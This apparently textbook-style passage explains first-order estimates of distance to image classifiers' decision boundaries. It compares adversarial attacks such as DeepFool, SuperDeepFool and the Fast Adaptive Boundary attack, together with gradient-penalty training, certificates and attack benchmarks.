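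A gradient parallel to the path from x to a point doesn't prove that the point is nearest. In the third example, the gradient at (2, 0) points exactly along that path.

### Repeating the estimate from nearby inputs

We can also add small random changes to the input and recalculate the estimate for each version. If we consider only the rival class with the smallest ratio, each repetition takes one forward and one backward pass.

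Estimates for nearby inputs should be similar, because moving an input changes its distance to the boundary by at most the distance moved. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and their estimates are 0.19 and 0.35, at least one estimate must be wrong by 0.075 or more. The test can reveal shattered gradients and small flat areas, but it does not show which estimate is wrong.

Agreement among the estimates is less informative, because all the nearby inputs may lie in the same flat area and random changes rarely point in the directions that matter most. Lee and colleagues compared the gradient at each test image with gradients at neighbouring points, for an 18-layer network trained on photographs in 256 categories. The median change was 777 when averaged over random neighbours, but 1,118 at the worst neighbour they found.

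*SORA* (2026) describes a similar check, called ELLE, that doesn't need gradients. It comes from Rocamora and colleagues (2024), who used it as a training penalty. ELLE draws two random points near the input, picks a third point on the line between them, and compares the loss there with the value linearly interpolated from the losses at the first two. This takes three forward passes.

The margin is better than the loss for testing the estimate, because the cross-entropy loss is curved even for a linear classifier. When the test uses the margin, a large difference shows that the margin bends somewhere between the points. A small difference has the same limitation as agreement among random neighbours.

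### Searching along the line

Calculating the margin at many points along the line of steepest descent shows where the approximation starts to fail. For example, we could check 100 evenly spaced points up to twice the estimated distance and find the first one where the classifier's decision changes. The distance to that point is an upper bound on the minimal distance, so if it is smaller than the estimate, the estimate is too large.

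*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives a quick way to refine the result. The attack takes one point on each side of the boundary, draws a straight line through their margins and runs the network at the point where the line reaches zero. This new point replaces the old one on the same side of the boundary, and the attack does this three times. In the first ReLU example, the margins are 1 at t = 0 and −49 at t = 10. The first step gives t = 0.2, where the margin is still 0.98, and the second gives the true distance of 0.39.

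A coarse search along a line can miss a short stretch where the decision changes and then changes back. For a ReLU network, we can avoid this by following the line from one linear region to the next, since the margin is linear within each region. Hanin and Rolnick's region counts suggest that this would take about 1,000 steps or fewer in a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons.

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) measures nonlinearity along the path of a single-step attack, up to twice the strength at which the attack first succeeds. It averages the squared differences between the true label's logit and its linear prediction at points on this path. Multiplying all logits by ten makes this measure a hundred times larger without changing any decision. To compare networks, it would be better to use the margin instead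 of the logit and divide the average by the square of the margin at the original input.

If the decision doesn't change along the line, the estimate may still be too large, because a nearer boundary may lie in another direction. Proving that the estimate is too small requires a certificate larger than the estimate, which a search along a single line can't provide.

For a ReLU network, the distance to the edge of the linear region can at least be used to prove that the estimate is exact. Calculating that distance requires the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues calculate these gradients without backpropagation by fixing which units are active, then running the resulting linear network once for each input coordinate and once for an input of zeros. An MNIST image takes 785 forward passes, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would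 take about 268,000, which they considered too demanding without a cluster of processors.

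## How training changes the estimate's reliability

Training can raise the first-order estimate by moving the decision boundary further from the data, which makes the classifier more robust. It can also raise the estimate without adding any robustness, by reducing the margin's gradient at the data points while leaving the boundary where it was.

Suppose an input has a single coordinate t, starts at t = 0 and has the margin 1 − t. Training might change this margin in either way:

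| Margin | Estimate | Minimal distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − t (before) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − 0.5t | 2 | 2 |
| 1 − 0.1t − max(0, t − 0.1) | 10 | 1 |

In the last row, the margin falls slowly until t = 0.1 and then slightly faster than before. Deep networks can easily have such flat spots, because their linear regions are usually tiny and many training methods evaluate the gradient only at the training images.

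An attack that recalculates the gradient at every step helps tell the two effects apart, because it can find a nearby boundary that the gradient at the starting point doesn't reveal. Robust accuracy under iterative attacks is therefore better evidence of robustness than a rise in the estimate.

### Training on the estimate itself

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, built a training loss from the first-order estimate. For an image x with label y and a rival class j, the loss is

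$$\max\left\{0,\;\gamma-\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\epsilon+\|\nabla z_y(x)-\nabla z_j(x)\|_q}\right\},$$

where z are the class scores, γ is the target distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The loss is zero once the estimated distance reaches γ. For a misclassified image the fraction is negative, so the loss also includes the estimated distance back to the boundary. The same formula works for hidden layers, with the layer's output in place of x.

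Lowering the denominator directly would require second derivatives. To save computation, Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant in each weight update and recalculated it at the next step. Each update is therefore meant to raise the margins, especially for images with small gradients, but not to reduce the gradients directly. However, an update can raise the margins by multiplying all the scores by a constant, which doesn't move the boundary.

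For CIFAR-10 test images, the average estimate was about 100 with the large-margin loss and about 70 with ordinary cross-entropy. That increase alone doesn't show whether the boundary moved. The large-margin networks also kept more of their accuracy under an iterative attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that the boundary did move, but the paper presents these results only as curves.

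The numbers in the paper's text come from weaker tests. On ImageNet, accuracy under a single-step attack of size 0.1 was 44%, compared with 33% for the ordinary network. Iterative attacks usually defeat ordinary networks almost completely at much smaller sizes, so this attack was too weak to measure robustness. The improvement of about 14% on CIFAR-10 was measured with perturbations computed on a different network.

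On MNIST, networks whose training loss rewarded a larger estimate at every layer withstood attacks better than networks whose loss rewarded it only at the input.

### Penalising the Jacobian

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* reduces the estimate's denominator directly. The method first trains a network in the usual way, then continues with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian. A network could reduce this penalty by shrinking all its logits, which wouldn't move the boundary, but the cross-entropy loss discourages this because it rewards large margins.

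The paper measured robustness mainly with DeepFool, an attack that repeats the first-order step until the decision changes. These are the average distances it found, as a percentage of each image's 2-norm:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial | 22.4% | 1.2% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 23.4% | 1.4% |
| Penalty on gradient differences between all pairs of classes | 29.0% | 2.1% |
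| Penalty on the Jacobian | 34.2% | 3.4% |

DeepFool is iterative, but it can make the same error as the estimate because the length of its first step is the estimate. In the last row of the one-coordinate example, this step goes from 0 to 10. The decision is different at 10, so the attack stops there and reports a distance of 10 instead of 1. An increase in DeepFool's distance may therefore come partly from the classifier being flatter at the data points.

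The Jacobian's average norm before and after the attack shows both effects on MNIST. In the ordinary network, it rose 34%, from 0.14 at the original images to 0.188 at the perturbed ones. The penalty lowered these values to 0.0315 and 0.055. The network became less sensitive all the way to the boundary, but the norm now rose 75% along the way, so the gradient at the original images became a less reliable basis for the estimate. After adversarial training, the two norms were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.143.

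The paper also used a single-step attack and an iterative attack that changes one pixel at a time. Against the iterative attack, the Jacobian penalty gave the best results on CIFAR-10, but the penalty on the loss gradient did better on MNIST.

### Input gradients and image size

Penalising the gradient of the training loss takes less computation, because each image has only one such gradient. It also gives the network another way to reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. The loss gradient weights each rival class's contribution by its probability, so a more confident network has a smaller loss gradient even if the gradient of its margin is just as large.

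*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* shows that penalizing the loss gradient's dual norm has the same effect, to first order, as training on a mix of original and attacked images. In tests on CIFAR-10, the two methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and training with a seven-step attack gave a similar one. But these tests used perturbations of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the 8/255 used in many CIFAR-10 studies, and the gradient can change little over such a small distance.

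The paper also explains why larger images can make a network more vulnerable. A unit that adds up d inputs usually starts training with random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/d, which keeps its output at about the same size for any d. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. The gradient's 2-norm doesn't depend on d, but its 1-norm adds up d values of this size and grows like √d:

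$$\|\nabla m\|_1\approx d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\sqrt d.$$

For a given margin, the estimated infinity-norm distance therefore shrinks as 1/√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so its estimated distance is one seventh as large. The paper proves this scaling for randomly initialised ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, almost regardless of their architecture.

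One experiment tested whether the gradient's growth with image size persists after training. CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying pixels, and a separate network was trained for each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the 1-norm of the loss gradient still grew like √d, where d is the input dimension. This growth was avoidable, because a network that averaged the copies before classifying would have the same smallest infinity-norm adversarial perturbations as the original network. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size, and removed it when the training perturbations were large enough.

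As training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Averaging the estimate over the training set can therefore make a classifier seem more robust than it is.

### Adding the linearisation error

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a bound that accounts for flat spots. Let ω(t) be the most that the margin can fall below its linear prediction, for any input and any perturbation of size up to t. No perturbation of size t can then lower the margin by more than t times the gradient's dual norm plus ω(t), so

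$$\frac{m(x)-\omega(t)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_q}\ge t\quad\text{implies}\quad d(x)\ge t.$$

Without ω(t), the largest t that meets the condition is the first-order estimate. A flat spot at x lowers the gradient in that estimate's denominator, but the steeper slope beyond it increases ω(t).

Finlay and Oberman measured both quantities in the 2-norm for CIFAR-10 networks. The last column shows the margin that an image with an average gradient needs for a guaranteed distance of 0.5:

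| Training | Average gradient norm | ω(0.5) | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 1.80 | 3.33 |
| Adversarial, up to 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Strong gradient penalty | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The class scores are probabilities, so no margin can exceed 1. In the ordinary network, ω(0.5) alone is larger than 1, so the bound can't guarantee a distance of 0.5 for any image. The penalty made the gradient about nine times smaller and the linearisation error 90 times smaller, so it did much more than flatten the classifier at the data points.

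Part of the reason may be how Finlay and Oberman calculate the penalty. They move the image a short distance in the gradient's direction and penalise the squared change in the loss, divided by the squared distance. If the loss is flat at the image but starts to rise within that distance, the penalty still reflects the rise.

Each image was attacked with four methods, one of which uses no gradients, and the smallest perturbation was kept. With perturbations of up to 8/255 in the infinity-norm, the network trained with the strong penalty was 41.3% accurate, compared with 54.0% after adversarial training and 1.1% after ordinary training. The paper's text gives the gap between the penalty and adversarial training as about five percentage points, but its table shows 12.7 at this size. Training with the penalty took less than half as long as adversarial training and gave higher accuracy on unperturbed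 images.

Finlay and Oberman estimated ω(t) from samples, much as CLEVER estimates the largest gradient, so their bound is not a certificate. At 8/255, their bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% for the network with the strong penalty, but the error rate under the attacks was 58.7%. They acknowledge that the bound fails for some images.

### Why adversarial training makes the loss more linear

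Adversarial training uses perturbed images that an attack finds during training. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, which takes several gradient steps and moves the image back within the allowed perturbation size after each one. Training against a single-step attack can produce a network whose loss curves so that the first gradient is misleading, which makes the attack fail. Projected gradient descent recalculates the gradient after each step, so the network has to keep the loss low across more of the allowed range, which would be harder if the loss curved steeply upwards.

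Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested how adversarial training changes a network's curvature. They took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained it for 20 more epochs, or passes through the data, on images perturbed by DeepFool. The curvature of the loss around test images fell sharply. Accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255 changed as follows:

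| Attack | Ordinary network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

For the ordinary network, the single-step attack missed most of the perturbations that the 20-step attack found. After fine-tuning, the two attacks' results differed by about four percentage points, so the gradient at the original image had become much more useful for finding adversarial perturbations.

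Training can flatten the loss without making the margin more linear. With two classes and a linear margin, the cross-entropy loss has a curvature of p(1 − p)g², where p is the predicted class's probability and g is the length of the margin's gradient. Reducing g therefore reduces the loss's curvature.

Another measurement suggests that the margin also became closer to linear. If a two-class margin is linear, the loss curves only in the direction of its gradient, so the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature is 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average cosine rose from 0.43 to 0.90 with fine-tuning. Two random directions would give about 0.02.

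The estimate's reliability depends heavily on the number of attack steps used in training. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* measured the largest gap between the loss and its linear prediction within 8/255 of a training image. The gap was around 10 for CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two attack steps, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear prediction useless.

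### Penalising nonlinearity directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tested whether low curvature is enough to make a network robust. Their method, CURE, takes a short step from x to x + hv, where v is a unit vector along the signs of the loss gradient, and penalises the change in the gradient:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hv)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2.$$

The CURE penalty depends only on how much the gradient changes near x, not on its size at x. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack needs around ten. Under a 20-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with CURE was 41.4% accurate, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training.

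Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered this accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving it at 44.5%. These results suggest that the network's accuracy under attack was not merely due to gradient masking.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* instead penalises the largest linearisation error. For each training image, a short search looks for the perturbation where the loss differs most from its linear approximation. The method penalises this difference and, with a separate weight, the change in loss estimated from the gradient for the same perturbation. The two terms correspond to the two parts of Finlay and Oberman's bound, but the search finds a separate error for each image instead of one limit for all images.

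In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, a network trained with this method had an accuracy of 52.8% under the strongest attack at 8/255, compared with 49.8% for the same architecture with adversarial training. Accuracy was 3.6 percentage points lower under the strongest attack than under the weakest iterative attack for the network trained with this method, and 8.2 points lower for the adversarially trained network, which therefore looked more robust under the weaker attack than it was. The paper also retested a published CURE network, which had an accuracy of 37.6% under the strongest attack. These were leading results in 2019 and are now mainly useful for comparing methods tested under the same conditions.

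### Collapse under single-step training

Training against a single-step attack can make the gradient at the data points almost useless. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with perturbations of 8/255. For about 23 epochs the network became more robust, and single-step and multi-step attacks raised its loss by similar amounts. Then its accuracy suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under a multi-step attack and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under the single-step attack.

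The network had learned to classify the one perturbed version of each image that the attack produced, but it still misclassified images under other perturbations of the same size. This is called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it with the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation limit. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear in that range, and it dropped sharply when catastrophic overfitting occurred. The same failure occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and only a few filters, so it does not require a deep network.

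Earlier researchers had delayed the collapse by starting each attack from a random point, and attributed the delay to the greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler reason, which is that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average in the 2-norm, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. When they stopped training before the collapse, a random start raised accuracy under a multi-step attack from 36.4% to 45.6%, and reducing the step from 8/255 to 7/255 without any randomness gave 45.4%. Random starts failed for perturbations of 10/255 or more.

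Their own remedy, GradAlign, penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. It prevented the collapse even for larger perturbations and gave nearly the same robustness as training with a ten-step attack.

Later methods tried to do this with less computation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the difference between the loss at the perturbed image and the linear prediction of that loss. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues found that comparing logits instead of gradients halved GradAlign's training time and gave better results. They then removed the comparison and reported that adding noise to the training images was enough to prevent the collapse.

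### Smooth activations and certified training

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that gradient penalties can work much better in networks with smooth activations. It penalised the 1-norm of the loss gradient in such networks and came close to the best robustness of the time without training on any perturbed images.

One plausible reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network contains no information about units that are about to switch on. A smooth activation changes its slope gradually, so the gradient at an image already depends on some of these units. Penalising the gradient therefore affects a wider area around the image. An activation with a very sharp bend, like the softplus in the earlier example, would have little of this advantage.

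The same work also trained networks to have input gradients that resemble the edges in an image, regardless of the gradients' size. These networks reached about 60% of the performance of the best methods, so a small gradient is not the only property at the data points associated with robustness.

Training on a certificate avoids the problem of flat spots, because a certificate never exceeds the true distance. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes two ways to do this. The first rewards a large certified radius for each correctly classified image. The second takes less computation and penalises an upper bound on the whole network's curvature. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, this bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds.

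In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prove that classifiers whose logit gradients at each training image are multiples of that image achieve "maximal local robustness". The result is subject to a limit λ on the difference between two classes' constant terms divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. They define this robustness by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the image, so the theorem is about the first-order estimate rather than the true distance.

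The limit λ rules out the trivial solution, a constant function with zero gradient. Walker and colleagues argue that forcing the gradients to zero would also severely damage the network's performance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimate under this limit is at most the length of the image plus λ. It reaches this maximum when the margin's gradient points along the image. If λ is also zero, the predicted nearest boundary point is a completely black image. The network's actual boundary could still be much closer in another direction.

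## Replacing the estimate with a search for the boundary

The first-order estimate predicts where the boundary lies from the margin and gradient at a single point. If the prediction is poor, we can move to the predicted boundary point, recalculate the margin and gradient there, and make a new prediction. This search ends at an input that the classifier labels differently, so the distance to that input is an upper bound on the minimal distance, while the estimate alone gives no bound.

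### DeepFool

DeepFool repeats the first-order step. Starting from the original input, it does the following:

1. Calculate the margin against each rival class at the current point, and the gradient of each margin.
2. Divide each margin by the dual norm of its gradient and choose the rival with the smallest ratio.
3. Move to the nearest point where the linear approximation of that rival's margin is zero.
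4. Stop if the network now predicts a different class. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

With two classes, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, these steps are a version of Newton's method. For example, the margin m(t) = 1 − t − 2t² reaches zero at t = 0.5. Newton's method starts from t = 0 and continues like this:

| Current t | Margin | Rate at which the margin falls | Next t |
|---|---|---|---|
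| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.32 | 3.4 | 0.506 |

The first step goes twice as far as necessary. A second would correct most of the error, but DeepFool stops at t = 1 because the class has already changed, and it returns a distance of 1 instead of 0.5.

If the margin flattens on the way to the boundary, as in the earlier example 1 − t + 0.24t², each step stops short of the boundary instead. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across, which makes the distance up to 2% too large.

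### Correcting the direction

DeepFool can also reach the boundary at a point that isn't the nearest to the original input. Each step takes the shortest predicted route to the boundary from the current point, and nothing pulls the search back towards the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, a and b, and the margin is

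$$m(a,b)=(1-b)\,e^{-a}.$$

The boundary is the line b = 1, so the boundary point nearest to (0, 0) is (0, 1), at a distance of 1. At (0, 0), the margin falls equally fast in both coordinates, and the first-order estimate of the distance is 0.71. DeepFool moves to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.7, 0.9), and arrives at about (0.71, 1). That point is 1.23 from (0, 0), which is 23% farther than the nearest boundary point. The extra distance comes from raising a, which made the margin smaller without bringing the input closer to the boundary.

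Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, revised the method to correct this. In the 2-norm, the perturbation that leads to the nearest boundary point must be parallel to the margin's gradient at that point. SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the class changes, calculates the gradient w at the point it has reached, x̃, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

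$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\frac{(\tilde x-x)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

If the network still assigns the original class to the new point, DeepFool starts again from there. In the example, the gradient at (0.71, 1) points along b, so the projection removes the change in a and gives (0, 1), the nearest boundary point. DeepFool usually takes several rounds to reach a curved boundary.

The correction doesn't guarantee the nearest point either, because a perturbation can be parallel to the gradient at a boundary point that is only a local minimum of the distance to the input. The projection can't work alone, since repeating it may shrink the perturbation to zero.

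The cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at its end point was 0.14 (82 degrees) for a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. SuperDeepFool raised the cosine to 0.72 (44 degrees), so even the corrected perturbations were often far from parallel to the gradient. For LeNet, a much smaller network, DeepFool's cosine was already 0.89.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also shortened DeepFool's perturbations to see when they would stop working. The success rate fell sharply only when the perturbations were cut to about 90% of their original length, so stopping too late typically added about 10%. In the paper's comparisons, SuperDeepFool's perturbations were shorter than DeepFool's by a third or more, which suggests that moving in the wrong direction added more length than stopping too late.

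The paper's condition for DeepFool's steps to converge to the boundary cannot be right as stated. It requires one distance to be smaller than the square of another, so we could satisfy it just by measuring the inputs in smaller units. Some functions on which Newton's method can jump back and forth forever would then meet the condition.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes an attack that biases every step towards the original input. At the current point, the attack approximates the boundary with the hyperplane for the nearest rival class, as DeepFool does. It then finds the point on this hyperplane nearest to the current point and the point on it nearest to the original input.

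Both points must keep every pixel in the valid range. DeepFool ignores the pixel limits when it calculates a step and clips the pixels afterwards, which can move the image off the hyperplane. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack includes the limits in the calculation and solves it exactly, which takes little more work than sorting the pixels. If no valid image lies on the hyperplane, the attack moves to the valid image closest to crossing it.

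The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. Writing P for the projection, xᵢ for the current point and x for the original input, it is

$$x_{i+1}=(1-\alpha)\,P(x_i)+\alpha\,P(x),\qquad \alpha=\min\left\{\frac{D_i}{D_i+D},\;\alpha_{\max}\right\},$$

where Dᵢ and D are the distances that the current point and the original input have to move to reach the hyperplane. When the current point is close to the boundary, α is small and the search stays near it, because the linear approximation is most reliable there. The paper caps α at 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and lengthens both projection steps by 5% to help the search cross the boundary.

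The attack also continues after the class changes. It records the distance if it is the smallest so far, then moves the image 10% of the way back towards the original and resumes. The search therefore follows the boundary while getting closer to the original image. In the two-coordinate example, with these settings and no limits on a and b, 20 iterations bring the distance to within 1% of the minimum.

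Each iteration takes two forward passes and the gradients for all classes. A variant saves computation on datasets with many classes by targeting one rival class per run, so it needs only one gradient per iteration. The attack can also restart from random points near the original input, which may lead it to a different part of the boundary.

The paper compared attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with five perturbation sizes each. In the 2-norm, the models' average accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 36.4% under the new attack with ten restarts and 35.6% with a hundred. Accuracy under DeepFool was up to 91.4 percentage points higher than under the best attack tested. The largest such gap for the new attack with a hundred restarts was 1.6 points.

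Another test used a CIFAR-10 model with very large logits. Projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million doesn't change the model's predictions, but it let the same attack, with a larger step, lower accuracy to 2.5%. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack lowered the original model's accuracy to 0.3%, because scaling the logits doesn't affect its steps. The attack could still fail if the margin has flat areas or sharp ripples.

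### Adjusting the norm during the search

Other attacks limit the size of the perturbation and adjust that limit as they go. This avoids having to choose the constant C in the older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus C times a term that rewards misclassification. If C is too small, the class doesn't change, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best C for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so the attack has to search for C separately for every image.

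Their own attack, DDN, has no such constant. In each iteration it takes a step of fixed length along the gradient of the loss, then rescales the whole perturbation to a chosen 2-norm. The norm grows by a small percentage if the current image is still correctly classified and shrinks by the same percentage otherwise. With 5%, for example, one increase and one decrease multiply the norm by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so an image that alternates between the two sides of the boundary slowly gets closer to the original. In the paper's tests, DDN took less than ten minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours.

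*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to other norms. Its attack, FMN, treats the chosen perturbation size as an upper limit and doesn't scale smaller perturbations up to it, since scaling up hinders the search when only a few pixels should change. FMN also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the margin.

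Until FMN finds a misclassified image, it limits the perturbation's size to the current size plus the first-order estimate at the current point. After that, the limit grows and shrinks by percentages that get smaller over time. A bad estimate therefore adds some iterations, but the later adjustments can correct it.

### Cost and perturbation size

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the attacks by the median 2-norm of their perturbations and the average number of gradients they computed per image. These are the results for two networks with ordinary training:

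| Attack | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: gradients | ImageNet: distance | ImageNet: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

DeepFool's median distance was about three times SuperDeepFool's, and the correction took only 11 to 14 more gradients. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 90,000 gradients on CIFAR-10 to reach a median distance of 0.12. On an MNIST network trained to be certifiably robust, however, the ALMA attack found a smaller median distance than SuperDeepFool (1.26 compared with 1.37), using 1,000 gradients rather than 52. DeepFool's median on that network was 5.31, with 43 gradients.

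These numbers come from SuperDeepFool's own developers. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a broader comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scores each attack against the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image, and an attack that always matches this distance scores 100%. In the 2-norm on CIFAR-10, DDN scored 92.9% with 998 backward passes. The version of DeepFool in Foolbox, a library of attacks, scored 40.6% with 255 backward passes, among the five worst implementations in this norm.

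DDN came first in this norm on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although it did worse than most of its rivals in the table above. Such disagreements may come from an attack's settings or implementation rather than the method itself. Cinà and colleagues found that two implementations of the same attack, APGD, scored 95.9% and 36.2% on ImageNet in the 2-norm. By default, one used a loss based on differences between logits and the other used cross-entropy.

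In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the same score to build ensembles, which run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation. Their selection procedure repeatedly gives more passes to the attack that improves the ensemble's score most per additional pass. An attack that does well alone may add little to an ensemble. For the 2-norm, the procedure chose ALMA, PDGD, and a new version of APGD that starts from the first-order estimate. It left out DDN and FMN, though it chose FMN for the other norms.

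On 13 defences that the selection procedure had not used, the average score in the 2-norm was 98.8% with 4,000 passes per image and 99.6% with 12,000. With 12,000 passes, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of the 13 defences in the 2-norm and on 10 in the infinity-norm. At the standard perturbation size in the infinity-norm, AutoAttack was still better by an average of 0.2 percentage points of robust accuracy.

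The study didn't test DeepFool or SuperDeepFool, and it included the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack only as part of AutoAttack. It therefore doesn't show whether SuperDeepFool, which uses a few dozen gradients, can compete with a modern ensemble. All the attacks available to the ensembles rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the results may be wrong for defences that hide gradients.

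### When to take another step

The size of a second Newton step is a rough estimate of the error in the first. For the margin 1 − t − 0.1t², the first step goes to t = 1 and the second moves back by 0.083, close to the actual error of 0.084. The estimate gets worse as the curvature increases. For 1 − t − 2t², the second step is 0.4 and the error is 0.5, but a step that large still shows that the first was badly wrong.

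One step is therefore enough if a second would be much smaller than the error we can accept and the gradient still points in nearly the same direction. For example, if we need the distance to within 10%, a second step of 2% of the distance is no reason to continue, but a step of 40% is. Like the other checks along a single path, this check can miss a nearer boundary in another direction.

If the second step is long or the gradient has changed direction, we should iterate and keep searching after the class changes. SuperDeepFool is a reasonable first choice in the 2-norm because it needs few gradients. A published claim that a model is robust needs a stronger test, such as an ensemble of attacks with several thousand passes per image, because a weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is.

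### Bracketing the minimal distance

More computation can make an attack's distance smaller, but the attack can't show how much smaller it could still get. The scores from AttackBench don't show this either, because they compare attacks only with each other. A certificate provides the missing lower bound. If L is a certificate and U is the distance of a successful attack, then

$$L\le d(x)\le U.$$

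For the margin 1 − t − 2t², the certificate from the largest nearby gradient gave a lower bound of L = 0.39, and the second Newton step reaches a point with a different class at U = 0.6. The minimal distance lies between these values, so the first-order estimate of 1 is too large. If we need a single number, the geometric mean √(LU) minimizes the worst-case error factor. Here it is 0.48, which is off by a factor of at most 1.24.

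The two bounds have to refer to the same problem:

- **Norm.** Both must use the same norm, or one of them needs converting. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by at most t gives a 2-norm of at most 28t. A 2-norm certificate of 0.28 therefore guarantees an infinity-norm distance of at least 0.01.
- **Rival classes.** An attack may aim at a single rival, because any change of class gives an upper bound. A certificate has to cover every rival.
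- **Pixel limits.** A certificate that ignores pixel limits is still valid when they apply. An attack that ignores them may end at an invalid image, and its distance is then not an upper bound for valid ones.

Most of the gap usually comes from the certificate. In the tests on small networks described earlier, certificates were much further below the exact distance than a strong attack's results were above it. Combining those figures gives an upper bound roughly two to three and a half times the lower bound. For large networks with ordinary training, the only certificate we can compute may be close to zero, in which case it adds little to the attack's upper bound.

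Comparing two models also requires both kinds of bound. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if its robust accuracy after 4,000 passes is below that of an established model after 12,000 at every perturbation size. More passes could only lower the new model's robust accuracy. But a stronger attack might lower the established model's too, so the comparison doesn't prove which model is more robust. Proving that the established model is more robust on a single input requires its certificate to be larger than the distance at which an attack fools the new model.

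## Measured accuracy: distance and ranking

Experiments can test the first-order estimate by comparing its value with the distance to the decision boundary, or by checking whether it ranks inputs correctly from the most fragile decision to the most robust.

A method can rank images correctly but estimate their distances poorly, or the reverse. If three images have distances of 1, 2 and 3, estimates of 10, 20 and 30 rank them perfectly but are ten times too large. If the distances are 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, estimates of 1.03, 1.01 and 0.99 are within 3% of the true values but reverse the order.

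Both tests need a reference distance. For most networks this comes from a strong attack, so it is an upper bound on the minimal distance, and the tests are reliable only if the bound is close to that minimum.

### How close attacks come to the true minimum

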